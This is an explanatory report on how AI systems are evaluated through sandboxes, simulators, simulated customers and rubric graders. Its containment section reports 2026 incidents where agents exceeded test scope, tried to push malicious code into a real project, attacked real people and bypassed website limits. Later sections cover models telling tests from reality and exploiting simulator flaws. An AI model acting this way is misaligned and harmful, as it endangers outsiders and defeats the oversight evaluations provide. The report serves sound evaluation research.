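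A larger test uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with one by a paid professional and judge whether it is at least as good. Many of the projects involve design, where a program could check that a file opens but not that a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects, the highest rate of any model, up from a best of 2.5 percent when the test came out. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

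### Realism against containment

All these comparisons favour making sandboxes more like real work, which for many tasks means giving the agent internet access. But an agent with internet access can affect people who haven't agreed to take part in a test. Several incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to combine realism with *containment*, which means keeping the agent's effects inside the environment.

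In July the UK AISI tested seven models on their ability to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a maintainer rejected it. AISI found that no harm resulted, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

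AISI stresses that no agent escaped from the sandbox, since the connection was open by design. The sandbox permitted far more than its designers had in mind. A test of whether the agent found the data would not have detected the attacks on strangers, because they changed nothing that such a test examines. The log contained evidence of them, but nobody was watching it. AISI noticed the incident only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

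In other incidents, designers were mistaken about what their own sandbox allowed. Anthropic reviewed four cybersecurity evaluations in which its model Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company then searched its logs, using Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

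Ordinary web tasks caused problems too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during evaluations and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the websites belonged to governments (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

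Telling the agent which people and websites are real may not be enough to prevent attacks. When UK AISI replayed its July scenario in a simulation, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

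This makes sandbox results harder to interpret, because a developer could dismiss bad behaviour in a test by arguing that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right, given that the model had reasoned in the same way when the people were real.

UK AISI paused its riskiest tests and, by October 1, had resumed most of its work. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access among the changes. The redesign matters because faulty instructions had led agents in some of the July runs to believe the task had no solution within its scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's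 cybersecurity tests.

Closing the connection to the live web limits what a sandbox can test. Designers can copy the tools and websites that a task needs into the sandbox, but an agent can then use only what they copied, and a copied website doesn't change or respond as the live one does. A test of whether an agent can book a hotel on the live web, for example, becomes a test of whether it can book one on a static copy.

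Live monitoring keeps more realism by checking the log as well as the end state. A fixed rule can block every address that isn't on an approved list, but it can't determine whether a form sent to an approved website is a reasonable part of the task or a false report to the police. Developers use models for these harder cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it runs. Deciding whether an agent is probing "aggressively" requires judgment, so a sandbox with an exact end-state test may still depend on a model's judgment to keep it safe.

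## Simulators that supply the reward

Some tasks involve things developers can't copy into a sandbox, such as a kitchen, a runway or an impatient customer. For these tasks, they build a simulator and compute the reward from what happens inside it. The end-state check can be as exact as before, but it applies to simulated events. A robot that puts a simulated cup on a simulated shelf passes, even if the sim-to-real gap would make it drop a real one.

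### Three kinds of match

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a simulator matches reality. People use the word for at least three kinds of match, which don't always go together:

- Matching in appearance means that the simulated world looks and behaves like the real one. Objects fall as they should, for example, or simulated customers write the sort of messages that people write.
- Matching in scores means that a system succeeds about as often in the simulator as in reality.
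- Matching in ranking means that if one system beats another in the simulator, it also does so in reality.

Suppose Ruth Adler's airline tries three AI agents on real customers and in two simulators, with these (invented) success rates in percent:

| Agent | Real customers | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 70 |

Simulator X's scores are never off by more than 8 points, but it wrongly ranks agent B above agent A. Simulator Y scores every agent 20 points too high but ranks them correctly. An airline that wants the best agent should use Y, while one that wants to know which agents will satisfy at least 60 percent of customers learns more from X. Either simulator could be the more lifelike. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a simulator can be visually convincing and still rank systems incorrectly.

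Training is more demanding than either use, because the simulator then has to be right about versions of the system that don't exist yet.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a system's simulated and real performance can differ. It treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the world moves to a new state. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. The policy's *value* is its expected total reward, with later steps counting for less. At a discount γ of 0.99, each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before, so the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

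The simulator can be wrong about the reward or about what happens next. Let ε_R be its largest error in the expected reward of any state. A state's transition error is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state, and ε_T is the largest such sum for any state. If the simulator moves 1 percent of the probability to the wrong next state, that state gets 0.01 too much and the others get 0.01 too little in total, so ε_T is 0.02.

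Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma for the gap between a policy's real value V and its simulated value V̂:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Transition errors have the larger effect because one wrong step also puts the system in the wrong state for all later steps. With a perfect reward, γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the right-hand side is 49.5, or about half the maximum value.

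This is too pessimistic, because the formula lets the simulator misplace the same probability again and again. Lobel and Parr prove a bound that nobody can improve:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

It gives 33 for ε_T = 0.01. For ε_T = 0.02 it gives 49.7, compared with 99 from the original formula. So if a simulator gets 1 percent of the probability wrong at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can still be off by about half the maximum.

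Their proof uses a two-state example that could describe a walking robot. The robot earns 1 point for every upright step, and in the simulator it never falls, so its value there is 100. In reality, 1 percent of its steps end in a fall from which it can't get up, and its value is about 50. Someone who checked single steps would find the simulator right 99 percent of the time. The same error matters less in shorter tasks. At γ = 0.9, where rewards matter over roughly ten steps, it allows a gap of only 8 percent of the maximum.

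The lemma describes the worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. Applying it requires knowing the largest error in any state, which nobody can measure for a complicated simulator. Developers usually measure the average error on data recorded under whatever policy was running at the time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for this situation, with an added term for how far the new policy's behaviour departs from that of the policy that collected the data.

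### Training finds the errors

Training moves a policy away from the recorded behaviour and towards high simulated reward. Some of that reward would also be available in reality, and some exists only because of the simulator's mistakes, but both raise the score equally. *RENEW* (2026) calls it *model exploitation* when a policy finds events the simulator gets wrong and earns returns from them that don't carry over to the real environment.

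Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underrate the best real policy and overrate the one that training picks. Both errors would rarely reach full size by chance, but training selects for high simulated value, which makes the overrating likely.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) gives an example of this. The researchers trained a humanoid robot to grab a box in a simulator that was a neural network. In one run the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an invisible force. The researchers then ran these policies on the real robot and used the recordings to correct the simulator. This removed both exploits,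 though further training in the corrected simulator could produce others.

Ordinary checks can miss such errors, because recorded data rarely show a robot trying to lift a box it hasn't touched. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* therefore recommends testing a simulator by letting a policy try to exploit it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies the same idea during training, by training the simulator against the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real value.

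### The robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that the main test of a simulator should be whether comparisons made in it hold in reality. They examined a navigation task from a 2019 competition held entirely in simulation. To succeed, a wheeled robot must stop within 20 centimetres of a given point in an unfamiliar room.

The researchers scanned a real lab room with cardboard obstacles, loaded the scan into the simulator, and sent nine trained models along the same routes in both. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute. To compare the results they introduced the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient*. If model i scores s_i in the simulator and r_i in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, the coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

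Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

A value of 1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In the airline table, simulator Y gets 1 despite its error of 20 points, and X gets 0.69.

With the competition's settings, the coefficient for success was 0.18. Nearly every model almost always succeeded in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely.

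Much of the problem came from collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The simulator then measured its path as a straight line between the start and end of the step, and that line could pass through the wall. Some models had learned to cut corners this way, so their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

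Kadian and colleagues tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, no sliding and no movement error, raised the coefficient for success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the coefficient rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

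The figure of 0.844 is probably too high as an estimate for new models or rooms, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best for these nine models in this room and then reported the result for the same nine. Turning off sliding is also justified on other grounds, since real robots stop at walls. More surprisingly, the simulator predicted reality best when every movement was perfect, even though real wheels are inexact. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the errors was wrong, in which case simulating the errors badly was worse than leaving them out.

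Their experiment also concerned testing, so it doesn't settle how best to train. Among the three models that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding did best on the real robot. It scored 0.61 on a measure that rewards short successful paths, against 0.33 and 0.44 for the others. Those two also differed in having trained with movement errors, so sliding may not explain the difference.

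### Rank violations and learned simulators

Researchers who compare robot policies now often report a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, take the largest real difference in success among those, and then average over all policies. In the airline table, simulator X ranks A and B in the wrong order, and they really differ by 10 points. The violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so the mean is 0.067. The measure penalizes ranking a bad policy above a good one much more than swapping two nearly equal policies.

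*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The average correlation between simulated and real rankings was 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70 respectively, and the rank violation was 0.128, 0.060 and 0.030. One simulator reproduced the real ranking perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking did not correlate with the real one when they changed the lighting and image quality.

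The best simulator was also the only one to reproduce the order of difficulty seen on the real robot, where unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. Briefly training the policies in this simulator before testing them raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, presumably because some had been failing only on its unfamiliar graphics. Too much of this training made the policies fit fixed movements and hid how well they generalised. These figures rest on five policies, each with 45 real attempts per type of change, so a policy's measured real success rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and the real ranking is itself uncertain.

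Newer simulators take much less work to build. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automatically reconstructs a scene from one video, including the shape, weight and friction of each object. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) use a network instead of a physics engine. They trained it on recordings of a real robot to predict the next video frame from the robot's actions. Policies trained on data from this simulator did about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real data. However, the simulator-trained policies learned to imitate a person steering the simulated robot, and this procedure does not search for the simulator's mistakes the way reinforcement learning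 does.

The evidence is less encouraging where a policy learns by reinforcement inside the network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt a published network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot 50 times a second. A policy trains on 100 predicted steps, or two seconds, at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. Networks trained to predict a single step did so more accurately than networks trained on longer runs, but their error after two seconds was 2.6 times as large. A network with 30 percent of its weights deleted kept 90 percent of its skill one step ahead but only 39 percent after two seconds.

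Better prediction did not lead to better walking either. Singh trained 18 copies of the published network a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Testing each simulator with a policy that could already walk identified the useful ones much better than prediction error did. The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground and uses Singh's own physics model in place of reality, so its numbers may not carry over to real robots. The result is still a reason not to choose a training simulator by its prediction error.

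### Varying the simulator and training on reality

*Domain randomisation* means training a policy in many versions of a simulator with different properties, such as friction, weight and lighting. If nobody knows how slippery a warehouse floor is, the policy is trained on floors with a range of friction so that it can't rely on one value. This also makes it harder to exploit the simulator's flaws, because a trick has to work in most versions to be worth learning.

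Domain randomisation can't correct an error that every version of the simulator shares. If the robot slides along walls in every version, varying the friction and lighting will not teach it to avoid walls. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) expect domain randomisation to fail when no setting of the simulator matches reality.

Another remedy is to continue training in reality. This works best when the policy already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise its real attempts may contain nothing it could learn the task from. Wagenmaker and colleagues had a robot arm learn to push a puck. Policies that had learned the task in the simulator failed in all six real trials. The researchers then trained policies in the simulator only to explore, ran them on the real arm, and used the resulting data to learn the task. This worked in all six trials. Six trials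 are few, but it is plausible that exploration transfers more easily than the task itself, since knocking a puck around takes less precision than pushing it to a target.

Training in the real world also requires a way to determine the reward there. A program can measure where a puck has stopped, but if the task is to advise customers, someone has to judge each real attempt, which is the expense the simulator was built to avoid.

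### Simulated customers

A simulated customer brings the same difficulties, because the agent's next state depends on what the customer writes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* ran τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent throughout, first with 451 people playing the customers and then with 31 language models. It scored each model's likeness to people from 0 to 100, averaging six components that cover how it wrote, shared information, asked for clarification and reacted to trouble, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent.

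The best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of them. The simulated customers were too polite and too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people, and 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent for people. The simulated customers also tended to give their details at the start, and when something went wrong they politely tried another approach instead of complaining as a person would.

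The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The researchers conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". This is probably part of the explanation, but people playing customers may also have forgotten a request or mixed up a date, which would make the final database wrong through no fault of the agent. The researchers themselves cite poor instruction-following to explain why the agent did worse with four specialised models than with people.

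The other main finding is that τ-bench's exact-match reward often differed from people's judgments. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, naturalness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

So the reward was largely unrelated to what these customers valued, but that doesn't mean it was wrong in 70.6 percent of the failed cases. A customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids may be delighted, but the airline would want that conversation scored as a failure. Faulty answer keys also account for some of the disagreement. An airline wants its rules followed and its customers satisfied, but the database comparison only partly checks whether the rules were followed and measures almost nothing about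 satisfaction.

Replacing the reward with a simulated customer's opinion doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55 percent of the rating scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18 percent for overall quality, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

Simulated customers are hard to improve through prompting. When the researchers described their findings in one model's instructions, some of its habits became more human, but its overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers either, though the newest models in the study's main table date from 2025. The study also used only one agent, so it couldn't test whether simulated customers would rank several agents as people do.

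*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) applies something like domain randomisation to simulated customers. A program writes a range of personalities for each task, such as terse, sceptical or frustrated, and an automatic search improves the program by comparing the resulting conversations with human ones. Judges who didn't know which customers were simulated took the new ones for people 80.4 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Agents trained with the new customers had 23 percent more success with live people than agents trained with the standard ones.

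This is better evidence than likeness alone, because the final test used real people. But for its airline and retail tasks, the search used conversations from the τ-bench study as its standard of human behaviour. Those conversations came from mostly English-speaking Americans who were paid to play a role. No personality represents customers who behave unlike any of them, just as no version of the sliding simulator included the bump sensors.

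### Language models in place of software

Language models can imitate both software and people, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models imitate software. They gave each model the contents of a database, a command, and the code that carries out the command, then compared the model's answer with the result of running the code.

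Overall, the models correctly predicted the contents of the database after a command between 32.5 and 42.3 percent of the time. They were right at least 99 percent of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. With five changes to make, no model exceeded 4 percent.

The test is strict, and some answers were impossible to predict, such as a time that the program reads from a clock. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do. But errors are especially harmful in a simulator when the reply is right and the underlying changes are wrong. When a command made three or more changes and the models got them wrong, four of the seven still wrote exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of cases. Ruth's agent would read that her flight had changed, while the simulated database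 had lost her payment record. The agent would have no way of noticing, and an end-state check could fail it for the simulator's mistake.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured the effect over whole tasks in a text-based game about household chores. Their agent completed 93 percent of the tasks in the real game and 97 percent when a language model imitated the game from a description. When the researchers replayed the agent's commands from the imitated game in the real one, only 3 percent of the tasks succeeded.

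In a typical failure, the agent used the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The imitation reported that the object was in place and stayed consistent with that for the rest of the session, so the agent never had a reason to look for the right command, "move". No training was involved, and the agent had guessed a sensible word without trying to exploit the imitation.

Long and colleagues built a better simulator from recordings of the real game, with explicit rules and a running record of the game's state. In this version the agent completed 88 percent of the tasks, and 85 percent succeeded on replay. A developer who looked only at success rates would have preferred the bad simulator, since 97 percent is closer than 88 percent to 93 percent. In a second game, about science experiments, the improvement was smaller. Success on replay rose from 45 to 60 percent, compared with 85 percent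 when the agent played the real game directly.

### When the system can tell

A system's score in a simulator is informative only if the system would behave the same way outside it. A system that can recognise the simulator may behave differently there. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that did this. Their software detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and its simulated drive would have been an adequate test of a car that didn't react to being tested.

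Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training could produce a similar split in behavior by accident. Suppose an airline trains its agent partly with simulated customers, who never object to a change they didn't confirm, and partly with real ones, whose complaints reduce the reward. If the agent can distinguish the two groups, it will learn to ask only real customers for confirmation, so it will look careless in a test with simulated ones. If the simulated customers are stricter, the agent will look more careful in the test than it is with real customers.

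Simulated customers are not hard to tell from human ones at present. The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses a simple classifier that separates the two by 19 features, such as message length and politeness, and the human judges mistook the standard simulated customers for people less than half the time.

A trivial clue that a conversation is simulated can greatly loosen the bound in the simulation lemma. Suppose every simulated customer writes order numbers in a format that no real customer uses. Even if the simulator is perfect in all other respects, no simulated message matches a real one, so ε_T is 2, its highest possible value. At a discount of 0.99, the bound then permits a gap of 99 out of 100. Developers can shrink the bound again by leaving the format out of the state description, but only if the agent ignores the format.

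Language models can also reason explicitly about whether a situation is real and reach the wrong conclusion, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the institute's July test. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or fewer because it expects someone to grade it. A developer who doesn't know which of these happened can't correct the score for the effect.

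A more lifelike simulator is harder for the agent to recognize, but a single noticeable detail that the developers fail to match can reveal it. Developers can instead give the agent the opening of a recorded conversation with a real customer and see how it continues. Everything the agent reads is then genuine, but the test covers only one reply, because the customer's answer to that reply would have to come from a simulator.

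## Rubrics that replace an overall judgment

When a task produces text, such as medical advice or a legal memo, there may be no end state to inspect and no good enough simulator of a patient or a court. Developers can instead check the text against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of detail in grading. *Holistic* grading gives one overall verdict, and *analytic* grading scores several aspects separately, such as accuracy and clarity. *Atomic* rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

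### Writing the criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models handle 5,000 health conversations. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. They wrote more than 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, and the rest concern matters such as communication.

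The guide's example is a woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Slightly shortened, the rubric is:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | 4 |
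| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Explains too technically | −2 |

Rubrics written by experts take time to build. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, that each item of one Chinese legal test took about three hours of expert time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less expert time. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions.

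One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives five points for using the formula and five for recommending about 150. An answer with a different cautious dose would lose five points even if physicians considered it equally good. In a chemistry example, the reference answer is one sentence but the rubric has seven criteria, so the model must have taken most of the criteria from the question or its own knowledge.

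### From rulings to one number

In HealthBench, a judge model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A single conversation can require 10 to 20 of these decisions. Judging criteria separately is meant to prevent the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression influences every decision.

A program then adds up the points. Let pᵢ be the points for criterion i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

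score = Σ pᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive pᵢ)

Penalties count in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the highest possible score is 1. An answer to the woman with diabetes that meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one scores 22/22. If it also makes up clinical information, it scores (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64. An answer that makes up clinical information and meets no other criterion scores −8/22. HealthBench keeps such negative scores for single conversations and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1.

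Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights instead. They label each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). They word pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. A blank answer avoids every mistake, so on a rubric with one criterion of each kind it would score 0.9/2.9, or 31 percent, while HealthBench's formula would give it 0.

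The wording of a pitfall also has to match the sign of its weight. The pitfall in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes the mistake. If its weight were positive, a judge that read it literally would reward answers for leaving out the risks.

### When minor points outvote a vital one

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes, and a rubric gives the reply 5 points for telling him to call an ambulance now. It also gives 2 points for each of six minor criteria, such as naming possible causes, asking about his medication and using plain language. The rubric totals 17 points.

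| Answer | Tells him to call an ambulance | Minor criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 6 | 12/17 = 0.71 |
| B | Yes | 3 | 11/17 = 0.65 |

Answer A wins, although following it could kill the man. The vital criterion has the largest weight, but when scores are added up, enough small merits can make up for any failure. The same can happen with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use, since two important criteria (1.4 in total) outweigh one essential criterion (1.0).

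One fix is to make the vital criterion worth more than all the minor ones together. If it is worth 13 points, A scores 12/25 and B scores 19/25. This also works with several vital criteria, as long as each is worth more than the minor ones combined, because then meeting every minor criterion can't make up for missing a vital one. But A would still get almost half marks.

A stricter rule sets the score to 0 unless the answer meets every vital criterion. A then scores 0, and B keeps its 11/17. The airline test τ-bench uses a similar rule when it multiplies two factors that are each 0 or 1. But under such a rule, one wrong ruling can give a good answer a 0. If a judge model correctly recognizes nine times in ten that a good answer meets a vital criterion, and its errors are independent, a good answer passes three such criteria only 73 percent of the time. The rule therefore works best with few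 vital criteria that are easy to judge.

A third option is to show the judge model the whole rubric with its weights and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way and warn that fixed sums "can be brittle". However, the score is then an overall judgment again, and nobody can recompute it from rulings on the separate criteria.

A judge model's scores can be far off even when it has the grading criteria. Nagl describes a test by Karp and colleagues (2025) that used a Polish exam for members of a public procurement appeals board. They gave a judge model the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three rulings written by language models. The committee had given the same rulings 8 to 37 points and failed all three for "cardinal errors", which are serious enough to fail a candidate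 on their own. Nagl recommends that rubrics define such errors in advance, but notes that nobody has tested whether this would have changed the result. If the judge model didn't notice the errors, changing the rubric's weights would not have helped.

### How well judge models agree with physicians

HealthBench tests its judge model by comparing the model's rulings with physicians' rulings on 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a *macro F1* of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" rulings and one for "not met" rulings. The F1 score for "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of physicians' "met" rulings that the judge matched and the share of the judge's "met" rulings that were right. Raw agreement would be misleading because 77 percent of the physicians' rulings were "met", so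 a judge that always ruled "met" would reach 77 percent agreement but a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

The model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, 55 to 75 percent of the time in both cases. This is a weak standard, since physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in rulings. Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked important context, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. Clearer test cases would therefore help, but probably not much, because ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

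Newer judge models have not obviously solved the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive ones on a sample from HealthBench, where they matched the physicians' majority on 70 to 80 percent of rulings. A judge that always rules "met" would do about as well on the full set. Across several other tests, the judges agreed with each other more than with people on criteria with graded levels, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated many of the same errors. A panel of judge models may therefore offer less protection against errors than its size suggests.

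How well judge models agree with people also depends on the form and subject of each criterion. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 between judge models and people for yes-or-no rulings, and about 20 points less when judges could also award partial credit. Some of that drop comes from having more options, which leave more room to disagree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the same judges and people on the same answers under different rubrics. Agreement between models and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among people on a more verifiable rubric, and 58 and 66 percent as high on two subjective ones. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer wording made judge models agree more with each other but not with people, so it is not a reliable fix.

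Even if judges ruled correctly on every criterion, that wouldn't show that the criteria measure good advice. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while GPT-4o scored 0.32. GPT-4o may give better advice than physicians, or the criteria may undervalue good short answers. Completeness is the largest group of criteria, so a physician who sensibly writes "come in tomorrow and we'll go through it" would earn few points. Comparing judges' rulings with physicians' on each criterion can't distinguish these explanations, because it tests only whether judges apply the criteria as physicians would.

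### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues were among the first to use rubrics for individual questions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. During training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31 percent relative to training in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7 percent.

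In a further experiment they trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

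Much of the gain seems to come from the information in the reference answer. A judge that saw the reference answer and gave an overall rating did almost as well as one that used a rubric written without it. The table also suggests that models can write rubrics as useful as physicians' when they have a good answer to work from.

HealthBench is a rubric test, which favours models trained on rubrics. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the test, so a model that learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would have looked better on HealthBench. The multiple-choice result avoids both problems, but the gain there was much smaller. Weights mattered surprisingly little. A version without the importance labels scored 38.8 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the full rubrics. Weights can still decide between two particular answers, as in the chest pain example.

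*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared the judges with experts more directly than earlier work. Three experts assessed each of 100 samples, and GPT-5-Thinking agreed with their majority on which answer was better overall in 75.3 percent of cases. The judge models were also stricter than the experts about whether an answer met a criterion. These comparisons used fixed sets of answers, and agreement may change as training optimises against the judge.

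### Rubric scores against overall verdicts

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether rubrics or overall impressions better identify good work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, set by asking for more or less depth, precision, nuance and so on. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either scored documents with an expert-written rubric or chose the better of two documents.

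The lawyers chose the document from the higher quality level in 66.9 percent of comparisons. Rubric scores put it ahead in 54.2 percent, barely better than chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. When the researchers pooled about 50 judgments per task, the ranking from comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the ranking from rubrics. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, documents from different quality levels earned the same points.

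However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers repeat some comparisons after reversing which document was longer, and estimate that length accounts for about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Removing that share would leave the lawyers a win rate of about 56 percent, close to the rubrics' 54. This correction may be too large, because thorough legal work is often long, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The lawyers who gave overall verdicts also always had a second document for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether an overall grade for a single document would beat a rubric score.

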